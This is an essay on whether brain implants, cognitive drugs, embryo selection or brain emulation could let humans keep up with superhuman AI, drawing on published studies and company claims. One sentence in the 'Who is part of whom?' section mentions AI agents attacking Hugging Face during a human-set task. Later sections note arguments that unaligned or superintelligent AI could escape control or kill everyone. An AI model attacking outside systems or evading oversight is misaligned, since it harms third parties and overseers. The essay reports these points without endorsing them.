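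In a study published by Anthropic in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67 percent. The sample is small, and the quiz came immediately after the task.

In a 2025 preprint from the MIT Media Lab, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Otto could pass that test with his notebook, which holds things he once knew, but most of these ChatGPT users had never taken the sentences in.

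All of this is evidence that people learn less of what they delegate, not that AI wears down abilities they already have. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that training on a mental task generally improves performance on that task but not thinking in general. If losing practice works the same way, someone who lets AI write all her code will get worse at writing code but may be no worse at planning a holiday.

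Still, handing mental tasks to devices may lead people to hand over more of them. New Scientist quotes Clark as saying that "offloading begets offloading", and reports his worry that dependence on online AI leaves people vulnerable if the services become unavailable. This worry fits his theory, since damage to an extended mind would be real damage.

### Who is part of whom?

The claim that people are already part machine supports the case for merger only if those machines include the AI systems that might take over. Musk equated the two in 2016, when he said that people who merged would have no need to fear an AI dictator "because we are the AI, collectively", according to Musk Wiki. Clark and Chalmers' own account doesn't support this step. Otto's notebook is part of Otto because it guides him in getting what he wants. An AI acting on its own aims plays no such role for anyone, even if people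 also carry chatbots in their pockets. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't extending anybody's mind, even though they were working on a task that humans had set.

Clark and Chalmers allow that a being with its own aims can hold some of another person's beliefs. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell to recognise people for him. Perhaps his knowledge of those names was partly in her head. But her opinions and plans were still her own, and if she had taken over his job, nobody would have said that he was still the coach. An AI could likewise remember things for us, even very well, and still be separate from us. Altman seems to see this distinction. The Nation (2026) quotes him writing in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The extended mind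 thesis might count such tools as part of us, but it gives no reason to count the entities as part of us too.

Suppose instead that the tool is part of the person, and the person then dies. Otto's notebook still contains the museum's address on 53rd Street, but there is no longer anyone who believes it or wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto as a biological organism coupled with outside resources, so the surviving notebook is only part of him. They also allow that experience may stay in the brain, in which case the notebook might have no experiences at all. A chatbot with forty years of a woman's notes in its memory would likewise be only a part of her, and it wouldn't become her just because she used to carry it around.

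The extended mind thesis might also allow a human to be part of a machine's mind. Clark says that the organism remains the core of an extended mind and "currently the most active element", in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*. "Currently" implies that this could change, and the article goes on to consider systems with a machine at the centre and humans as the extension. Suppose a courier's app chooses his route and his next job and has him photograph each parcel on the doorstep. The app uses his eyes and legs much as Otto uses his notebook. If such a system counted as having a mind, the parity principle would give us some reason to call the courier part of it.

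In lectures given in Lisbon, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that many humans are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and that separate companies' AI services could organise themselves into larger systems that nobody knows how to align. Altman's description of phones that tell us what to do fits her picture better than it fits Otto's. People in the network would certainly have joined with AI, but the network would already have the leading role.

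## How much can brain-computer interfaces do today?

People who hope to merge with AI look to implants for a closer connection, because a person who uses a phone or a chatbot is still easy to tell apart from it. Today's implants let paralysed people move a cursor, type and steer a robotic arm by trying to move their own limbs. This can transform their lives, but no implant has yet given anyone a new fact or made anyone better at reasoning.

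### From electrode to command

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and that an electrode can pick up if it is very close to the neuron. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a hair. According to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026), a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the area that plans and carries out voluntary movement, because the work is too fine for a surgeon's hands and the threads must avoid blood vessels.

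The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer running a decoder, a program that turns patterns of spikes into commands. Engineers have to fit the decoder to each user. She watches a cursor move across a screen and tries to follow it with her hand, though the hand stays still. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when she aims right and 10 when she aims left. Its rate varies too much between attempts to be a good guide alone, but the decoder can combine hundreds of neurons into a good estimate of where she wants to go. She then controls the cursor herself and corrects it when it strays, as anyone does with an unfamiliar mouse.

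A typing system from BrainGate, a long-running academic research programme, shows the user a picture of an ordinary keyboard on which each letter has its own finger movement. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes the movements as a finger going up, going down or curling. The user attempts the movement for each letter, and the decoder estimates which letter it was. When the signal fits more than one letter, a language model chooses between them. For example, if the third letter of a word could be E or R, and the first two were T and H, the model will usually choose "the".

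These interfaces work because the motor cortex is a convenient place to record from. Neuroscientists know roughly what it does, a volunteer can attempt a movement on request, and anyone can see whether the cursor went the right way. Fitting a decoder to half-formed ideas would be much harder, because nobody could check its output against a correct answer.

### Why writing lags behind reading

Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, because engineers have to create activity in the right cells at the right moments instead of sampling activity that is already there. Current from an electrode excites whatever neurons are nearby, including many with unrelated functions. And for most kinds of mental content, nobody knows which pattern of activity to create.

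Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to send detailed information to the brain. In some forms of blindness the light-sensitive cells of the eye die while the nerve to the brain survives, so several companies implanted electrodes to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work all the patients are still legally blind. Implants have had more success sending crude signals, such as a sense of contact. One paralysed volunteer with electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch could feel when a robotic hand had gripped something, and roughly halved the time he took to pick up and move objects. Other implants detect the start of an epileptic seizure and interrupt it with a pulse.

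Neuralink's programme is also further along in reading from the brain than in writing to it. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling devices and for decoding speech, both of which read from the brain. The trial for restoring vision, which would write to the brain, is "upcoming", and the milestone the page gives for it so far is an implant in a blind cat called Kaya.

Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a pianist, whose ability lies partly in her cortex but also in how it works with her spinal cord, the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and what she expects to hear. If engineers copied her cortical activity into a beginner with smaller hands, it would be wrong for those hands. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice but can't replace it. He leaves open whether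 a device could write in facts or abstract concepts, which matter more for anyone hoping to reason alongside an AI. Two people who know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal probably don't store it in the same connections, so there may be no standard pattern to copy.

### Threads, films, veins and sound

Developers of rival devices disagree mainly about how close a sensor has to be to the neurons. Closer sensors pick up a clearer signal but require more dangerous surgery.

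Precision Neuroscience lays 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, on a film that is thinner than a hair and doesn't pierce the tissue. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for use for up to 30 days at a time, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* reported. For now surgeons use it to map brain activity during operations, which gives the company data for its decoders, though mapping isn't its final goal.

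Synchron's implant doesn't require opening the skull. Doctors push a small mesh tube, like the stents that hold arteries open, through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The tube has only 16 electrodes, and the vein wall separates them from the neurons, so they pick up the blurred activity of large groups of cells. Users can select items on a screen with this signal, but it isn't enough for the fast typing that Neuralink and BrainGate aim for.

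Merge Labs, Altman's startup, said at its launch in January 2026 that it would connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and exchange signals with them by ultrasound, which travels deep into tissue. One way to do this might come from the work of a founder, the Caltech engineer Mikhail Shapiro. Some bacteria make microscopic gas-filled protein shells that scatter sound. Shapiro's laboratory has altered the shells so that their echo changes when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does when a neuron fires. If a person's neurons made such shells, a scanner might track the activity of very many cells at once without wires near them. But doctors would first have to deliver the genes for the shells to those neurons, the skull distorts ultrasound, and calcium rises and falls much more slowly than the neuron's electrical signal. This approach could eventually reach far more of the brain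 than threads can, but it is the furthest from use.

Meta's Brain2Qwerty, now in its second version, decodes typing from outside the head, without surgery. In tests of the first version, published in 2025, 35 healthy volunteers typed sentences while researchers recorded their brain activity with either electrodes on the scalp or a scanner that measures the brain's faint magnetic fields. With the scanner, the decoder got 32 percent of characters wrong on average, and 19 percent for the best volunteers. The volunteers were actually moving their fingers, which paralysed users can't do, and the scanner is a huge machine in a shielded room. Recording through the skull also blurs together the signals of millions of neurons, and better software can only partly undo that.

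### What the trials have shown

Neuralink received the FDA's permission for its first human tests in May 2023. JoJo Platt, a strategist in the field, told STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023) that the company was "almost two decades behind" on first human use, since BrainGate had put electrodes in a paralysed man's cortex in 2004. Neuralink has moved quickly since then, and says it had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. In January it also reported no serious adverse events caused by the device, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026). But in the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation in 2024, some threads pulled out of his brain and his control got worse, until the company rewrote the software to make better use of the remaining electrodes.

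Participants now use their implants for more than playing chess. Billy, who is paralysed by a spinal cord injury, has used his to drive cars and fly aircraft in the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). Another participant, Nick, has fed himself with a robotic arm.

Neuralink's speed figures are self-reported. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), on the enthusiasts' site Tesla North, repeats the company's claims that people with working hands use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants have beaten this range. Engineers usually measure speed with a grid of squares, where the user has to click whichever square lights up. Each correct click is worth more bits on a grid with more squares. On a grid of 1,025 squares, a correct click is worth 10 bits by the usual formula,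 so one correct click a second scores 10 bits per second. Wrong clicks lower the score.

Neuralink also says that participants who imagine moving their fingers on a keyboard have typed at up to 40 words a minute, and that its speech trial aims for 140, about the pace of conversation. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the best user of the BrainGate typing system reached 22 words a minute, with an error in 1.6 percent of words. That result comes from a published study, and the error rate matters as much as the speed. A speech implant that Stanford researchers described in 2023 reached 62 words a minute, but it got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary.

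On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The trial, called LINK, is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial and not the implant, and that the announcement didn't say how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the trial will test whether the implant makes people more independent in daily life and stays safe and reliable over time.

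Neuralink's leaders have said they hope to put an implant in a healthy person by about 2030. A healthy person would have much less to gain than someone who can't use their hands. By the company's own figures, the implant's best users control a cursor about as well as people using a mouse, and type more slowly than a good typist. To justify brain surgery on someone with working hands, the implant would have to offer something that hands can't.

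### Ten bits per second

Musk says that humans "have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, think he has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever part of the body carries it out.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure how many bits per second a person produces, Zheng and Meister ask how many different actions the person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist copying a manuscript, how hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An expert copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per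 second.

Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which muscles couldn't be the limit. In blindfold contests, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so a champion who memorizes one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The eyes and other senses collect roughly a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister say nobody can yet explain why so little of this gets through.

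At 10 bits per second, the typist would produce 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes, if she typed without stopping for a 16-hour waking day. That is less data than many photographs on a phone take up, but at 1 bit per character it is also the information in about 115,000 words of English, the length of a fairly long novel.

The same calculation lets us compare implants with ordinary communication. The table uses five characters per word and 1 bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do.

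| | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 | Published study |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 | Company's claim |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 | Published study |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 | Company's aim |
| Clear spoken narration | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

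Neuralink's typists score only a third as high as its cursor users, because the grid test treats every square as equally likely, while the next letter in a text is often predictable and so conveys less information. The table also suggests that if Neuralink meets its target for speech, a paralysed user will communicate about as fast as anybody else, so a healthy user would gain almost nothing.

Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief behind Musk's plan, that many thoughts are waiting to get out at once. It feels that way because a person could do or think any of about a thousand things at any moment, but the thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, and say he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific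 American, agrees that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

Paradromics, which makes brain implants, has an obvious interest in disputing this. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the figure leaves out much of what the brain does. Describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each, and 10 readings a second. The brain controls posture while also making the decisions Zheng and Meister count.

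Angle's figure is generous because it treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others, whereas an elbow tends to move with the shoulder. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) gives better support. It had people repeat full-body movement sequences, counted only what they could reproduce as information, and found between 640 and 1,653 bits per second. Zheng and Meister leave dancing out of their survey because they think its rate would be hard to define. The rates in their table range from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

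Angle also objects that a device handling only 10 bits per second couldn't give people who have lost their sight or the use of their arms the experience they want back. In a fairground game, for example, a player might throw a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. Each throw involves a one-bit decision. Someone could play by hearing "cat" and saying "left" to a robot, but she would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun.

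This is a good argument for better implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's argument. He wants a faster link so that people can think alongside AI, and that depends on how fast a person forms thoughts and makes choices, which Zheng and Meister tried to measure. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that counting unconscious control of the body would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he also found their case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Angle himself accepts that today's implants already carry enough data if judged purely by task performance.

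These measurements leave some room for doubt because they all come from people using ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang points out that nobody has measured how fast a hidden stream of plans or meanings might run before it reaches the senses and muscles. If a faster stream exists, an implant might tap it. The cube and card results hardly depend on muscles, so they make a much faster stream unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

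More electrodes would help even if the limit is real. Angle compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. A decoder likewise needs a detailed recording to recover a simple intention. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second from its own implant, but its test involved identifying which tones sheep were hearing from their recorded brain activity. The result shows how much information the hardware can carry, but it is weak evidence of how fast a person could use it.

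### From a communication aid to a reasoning aid

An implant that let a person type at the speed of speech would speed up her writing without adding to her reasoning ability. To do that, an implant would have to do at least two things that no present device does: pick up the meaning of the problem she was working on, and return an answer she could use without reading or hearing it. Researchers have made partial progress on the first. They have used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined, but the gist would not be enough to follow an argument. They have hardly started on the second, since implants can't yet restore useful sight, let alone convey a proof.

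Better hardware would also make it harder to tell whether an implant's output is the user's own. Jiang points out that the brain prepares many words and actions that the person then drops. An implant that recorded everything would pick these up too, and software would have to separate them from the ones the user meant. Asking the user to confirm each one would bring the speed back down towards 10 bits per second, while letting the software decide would keep the speed but make the output partly the software's. The BrainGate typing system already lets software decide in a small way when its language model chooses between letters, though the user can see the resulting word and object to it.

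An outside AI could do the reasoning instead, with the implant only carrying questions and answers. Engineers could probably build that within a few years by connecting a speech decoder to a chatbot and sending the replies to an earpiece. But the user would need surgery to consult an AI in much the same way people already can on a phone.

Neuralink can't apply to sell a device until the LINK trial has recruited patients, followed them and reported its results, so a commercial device for paralysed people before the end of the decade would be fast. The first healthy user might follow around 2030 if the company meets its own target, but Musk's companies have often missed theirs. There is no prototype or trial of a device that adds reasoning ability, and no agreed scientific basis for one. The field took 19 years to get from BrainGate's first patient to a speech implant that produced 62 words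 a minute with about one word in four wrong. A reasoning implant before the 2040s would be surprising without a great deal of help from AI. That would be too late if superhuman AI arrives around 2027 or 2028, and having one in time is only barely possible if it arrives around 2050. AI could speed up the decoding and perhaps the neuroscience, but surgeons would still have to wait years to learn whether an implant harms a healthy brain.

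## Could drugs or genetics raise human intelligence in time?

People are already trying to enhance cognition without brain implants. Some healthy people take drugs in the hope of thinking better, and some parents pay companies to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. But the drugs do very little, and an embryo chosen today won't be an adult until the late 2040s.

### What the drugs do

The best-studied drugs are modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, an ingredient of Adderall. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared them with a placebo in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. It measured each effect in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores differ. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, which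 would move an average person to about the 55th percentile. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, that would be just under 2 points, although these studies used narrower tests of memory, attention and self-control. Methylphenidate's overall effect was 0.21, or about 3 points on the same scale, with the largest improvements in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

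Another meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), covered 19 single-dose trials and found almost the same figure for modafinil, 0.10. These are laboratory results, and Roberts and colleagues concede that the experiments don't resemble the way most people use the drugs. A tired doctor on a night shift may well gain more.

The drugs look worse on harder tasks. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart*, gave volunteers the knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a bag's weight limit. On each of the three drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves than on a placebo, but packed bags that were worth less. Many who were above average on the placebo fell below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people more motivated but also made their searching more random.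 A healthy, rested person can probably gain a few points at best, and only until the dose wears off.

### What a polygenic score predicts

Genetics could, in theory, raise intelligence more than drugs could. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) typically produces about five viable embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each from a few cells. A company can then give each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by studying hundreds of thousands of adults and looking for variants that are slightly more common in people who do well on a cognitive test. The score is a statistical forecast, so calculating it doesn't require knowing what any of the variants does in the brain.

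Scores are less useful for comparing embryos than for comparing strangers. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so their scores differ less, with only half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) found in the whole population. Part of a score's success with strangers also comes from things other than the genes a child inherits. *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the geneticist Shai Carmi's lab, explains that a score partly reflects people's ancestry, and partly their parents' genes and so the kind of home they grew up in. Embryos from one couple share all of that, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

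The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

expected gain = (standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings) × (expected best of *n* draws)

The second term is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose a couple has ten embryos, and a score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ through genes that the children themselves inherit. The variance of IQ is 15 squared, or 225, so the score explains 22.5. Half of that, 11.25, lies between siblings, so the standard deviation of their predicted IQs is about 3.35 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about 5 points.

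Improving the genetic score used to choose embryos helps more than creating more embryos. The gain rises with the square root of the variance the score explains, so a score that explained four times as much variance would double the gain. To double it by adding embryos, a couple would need about a thousand instead of ten.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known early estimate, a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples whose children's IQs differed, for genetic reasons, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives their figure. But this assumes that the genetic score used to rank the embryos captures every genetic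 difference between siblings, which is equivalent to explaining 50 percent of the variance in IQ in the population, and no score comes near that.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing genetic score that explained about 4 percent of the variation in intelligence. They estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. How much better scores can become is disputed. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used estimates that common genetic variants explain at least 33 percent of the variation, and put the upper limit on the gain at 9 points. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev relies on a sibling study that puts the ceiling on variation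 explained at 14 percent. The sibling figure is the better guide to embryo selection because it excludes the effects of ancestry and upbringing.

| Variance the score explains | Expected gain, best of ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% | About 3 points | Score tested by Karavani and colleagues |
| 10% | About 5 points | Worked example |
| 14% | About 6 points | Ceiling in The Infinitesimal |
| 33% | About 9 points | Ceiling in Gwern |
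| 50% | About 11.5 points | Assumption of Shulman and Bostrom |

All these gains are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case in which the score explains 15 percent of the variation in IQ and the couple has ten embryos. The chosen child's expected IQ is 106, but 95 percent of such children would score between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below the population average. They also tested the method on 28 real families with about ten grown-up children each, using height, which genetic scores predict much better than they predict IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family's average.

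### The companies selling it

Nucleus Genomics, a startup backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced its newest model in September 2026. Its founder said the model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026), 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without the test, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst, so the company's own paper puts the benefit at about 7 points.

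Nucleus says its score explains about 19 percent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting 19 percent into the formula does give about 7 points, but the 19 percent itself is in doubt. It is above Gusev's ceiling, though part of the difference may come from Nucleus's adjustment for the unreliability of the test, which measured verbal and numerical reasoning in UK Biobank volunteers. Karavani and colleagues expected a 7-point gain to require data from around 10 million people, and Nucleus says it trained the score on about 500,000. Newer statistical methods might explain this, but outside researchers would need to replicate the result in other families. The company's test families were all of European ancestry, and such scores work considerably worse in other populations.

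A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's complaint fits the family data on height, where a somewhat stronger score picked out the tallest child only a quarter of the time. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use.

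Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus that also screens embryos for IQ, along with height and longevity. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports on a Nucleus customer who paid about $10,000, which most families couldn't afford.

Selecting for many traits at once also reduces the gain in each. If parents give equal weight to four traits with unrelated scores, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they chose for that trait alone. Selecting for one trait can also affect others, since variants linked to higher IQ are on average linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia.

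### Editing and repeated selection

Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle do much more, because parents would no longer be limited to the embryos they produced. Gwern argues in *Embryo editing* that the gains from each edit would add up. If each correct change raised IQ by a fifth of a point, a hundred would raise it by 20 points.

It is hard to find the right variants to edit. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them only slightly. A variant in a polygenic score is often just a marker that people tend to inherit along with the one that matters. Such markers can help in choosing an embryo, but editing them would not raise intelligence. Each edit can also damage DNA elsewhere in the genome.

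So far, embryo editing in practice is far behind the theory. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, after trying to change a single gene to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In May 2025 several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy, and US law bars the FDA from reviewing applications to try it. Later that year journalists reported that a startup called Preventive had raised about $30 million, with Sam Altman among its backers, to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Preventing a disease caused by one gene is much easier than raising intelligence.

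Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a way to repeat selection without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Several rounds could produce a far larger gain than one. But nobody can yet do this in humans, and the resulting children would be less closely related to the people raising them. Without such a method, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

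### Twenty years of growing up

A child from an embryo chosen at the start of 2027 would turn 20 in late 2047 and 25, perhaps just finishing a doctorate, in 2052. Even if superhuman AI does not arrive until around 2050, as in the slow forecasts, the first selected children would only be starting their careers. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post from the effective altruism community, makes this objection. The post's reply is that if AI is 40 or 50 years away, getting enhanced people ten years sooner would still reduce the risk.

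This reply has some merit, because a small rise in the average makes a large difference at the top. If selection raised a large group's average IQ by 7 points, about three or four times as many of its members would score above 145, where many outstanding scientists presumably are. That would help research in the 2050s, but it would come nowhere near letting humans keep up with superhuman AI.

### Augmenting people while AI waits

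Some of those most worried about AI have a different use for enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill us all. They want governments to halt frontier AI development and humanity to use the time to make some people much smarter. They make their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website.

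Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem can be solved, but that today's researchers aren't good enough to solve it, or even to know whether they have. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. They don't think asking an AI to do the work would help, because an AI clever enough to succeed would be clever enough to be dangerous, and we couldn't check its answer. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own mistakes and stop trusting ideas that only sound good. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such people would start with ordinary human motives, because they would still have the same kind of brain and emotions as the rest of us, while an AI trained to sound human might have neither.

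This is almost the opposite of merger. Yudkowsky and Soares keep humans and AI separate, and want humans to become capable enough to decide what AI to build. They do not object to posthumans as such. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that both of them "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures".

They also reject the idea that enhancement lets people keep up. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page on the site, answers "No" and compares enhanced humans to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology to race a Model T. A mechanical horse that could beat a car may be possible, but nobody would have finished it before the cars arrived. They say their plan can't run alongside AI development, because even brilliant researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and an arms race wouldn't give them that long.

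The proposal has weak points even if a halt holds. Seven IQ points won't make anyone smarter than Einstein, so the plan needs large-scale editing, repeated selection or some method for adults that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares have talked to biotech researchers who see promising approaches, but they admit that success is very uncertain. The reassurance about motives is also strongest for modest enhancement, but the plan calls for people smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such a group might try to seize power, and would want its members to be visibly altruistic and enhanced only slowly. The blogger tsvibt, who supports the idea, lists value drift, a gradual change in what the enhanced people care about, among its problems in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Some of the enhanced people could also work on more powerful AI, which would make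 the world more dangerous if the halt failed.

Timing is the greatest difficulty. If "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, started as embryos in 2030, they would be ready to work in the early 2050s. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last until the 2060s. The voluntary slowdown that the head of Anthropic has called for would fall far short of that.

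## Could a human brain be emulated before superhuman AI arrives?

Mind uploading can't start until someone has emulated a human brain, and so far nobody has fully emulated even a worm's. The most optimistic expert estimate for a human brain is the late 2040s, which is later than most forecasts for superhuman AI.

Gradual replacement wouldn't avoid the problem, because it is also emulation, done one patch of brain at a time. An engineer would have to know how each patch responds to every signal it receives and how experience changes it.

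### What an emulation needs

The best-known early plan is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. They also asked whether the model would need only the electrical behaviour of each neuron or also the chemistry inside every cell, which would take far more scanning and computing. The experts at their workshop leaned towards detailed electrical behaviour. Nobody has settled the question since, and a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

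The standard account of the field today comes from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. They say an emulation requires three capabilities:

1. Recording the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. Mapping the connectome.
3. Building a computer model from both kinds of data.

Recordings matter because a digital neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, and the best way to set those numbers is to compare the formula's output with a real neuron's. In the simplest kind, incoming signals raise a voltage that leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Researchers have to set the leak rate and the threshold. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), says that even an uncomplicated digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 such numbers.

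The connectome supplies the model's wiring, but to preserve a person, the model would also have to learn, because connections in a living brain strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish. The minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation includes nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, different types of cell and spikes at a realistic speed, but not learning. Schons's criteria also include learning, hormones and some cells that aren't neurons.

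Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Schons estimates that about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs) could run a very simple model of a human brain, though slowly, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, and recordings of brain activity are the hardest data to get. Microscopes can now record about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings per second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion.

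Capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would reach the whole mouse brain in about 40 years and the whole human brain in about 85. Schons therefore expects researchers to work out how neurons behave from the structure and molecules they can see in a dead brain. He calls this approach speculative and thinks too few people are exploring it.

### From the worm to the human brain

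The table summarises what Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons report for each species, with fly and worm results from 2026 added.

| | Neurons | Activity recorded | Connectome | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Complete, for about ten worms | Crawls in simulation, can't learn |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | In progress | Basic whole-brain models |
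| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Partial | Complete | Feeds, grooms, finds odours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to a million neurons | One cubic millimetre | Single regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a thousand neurons at a time | One cubic millimetre | Full number of neurons, guessed wiring |

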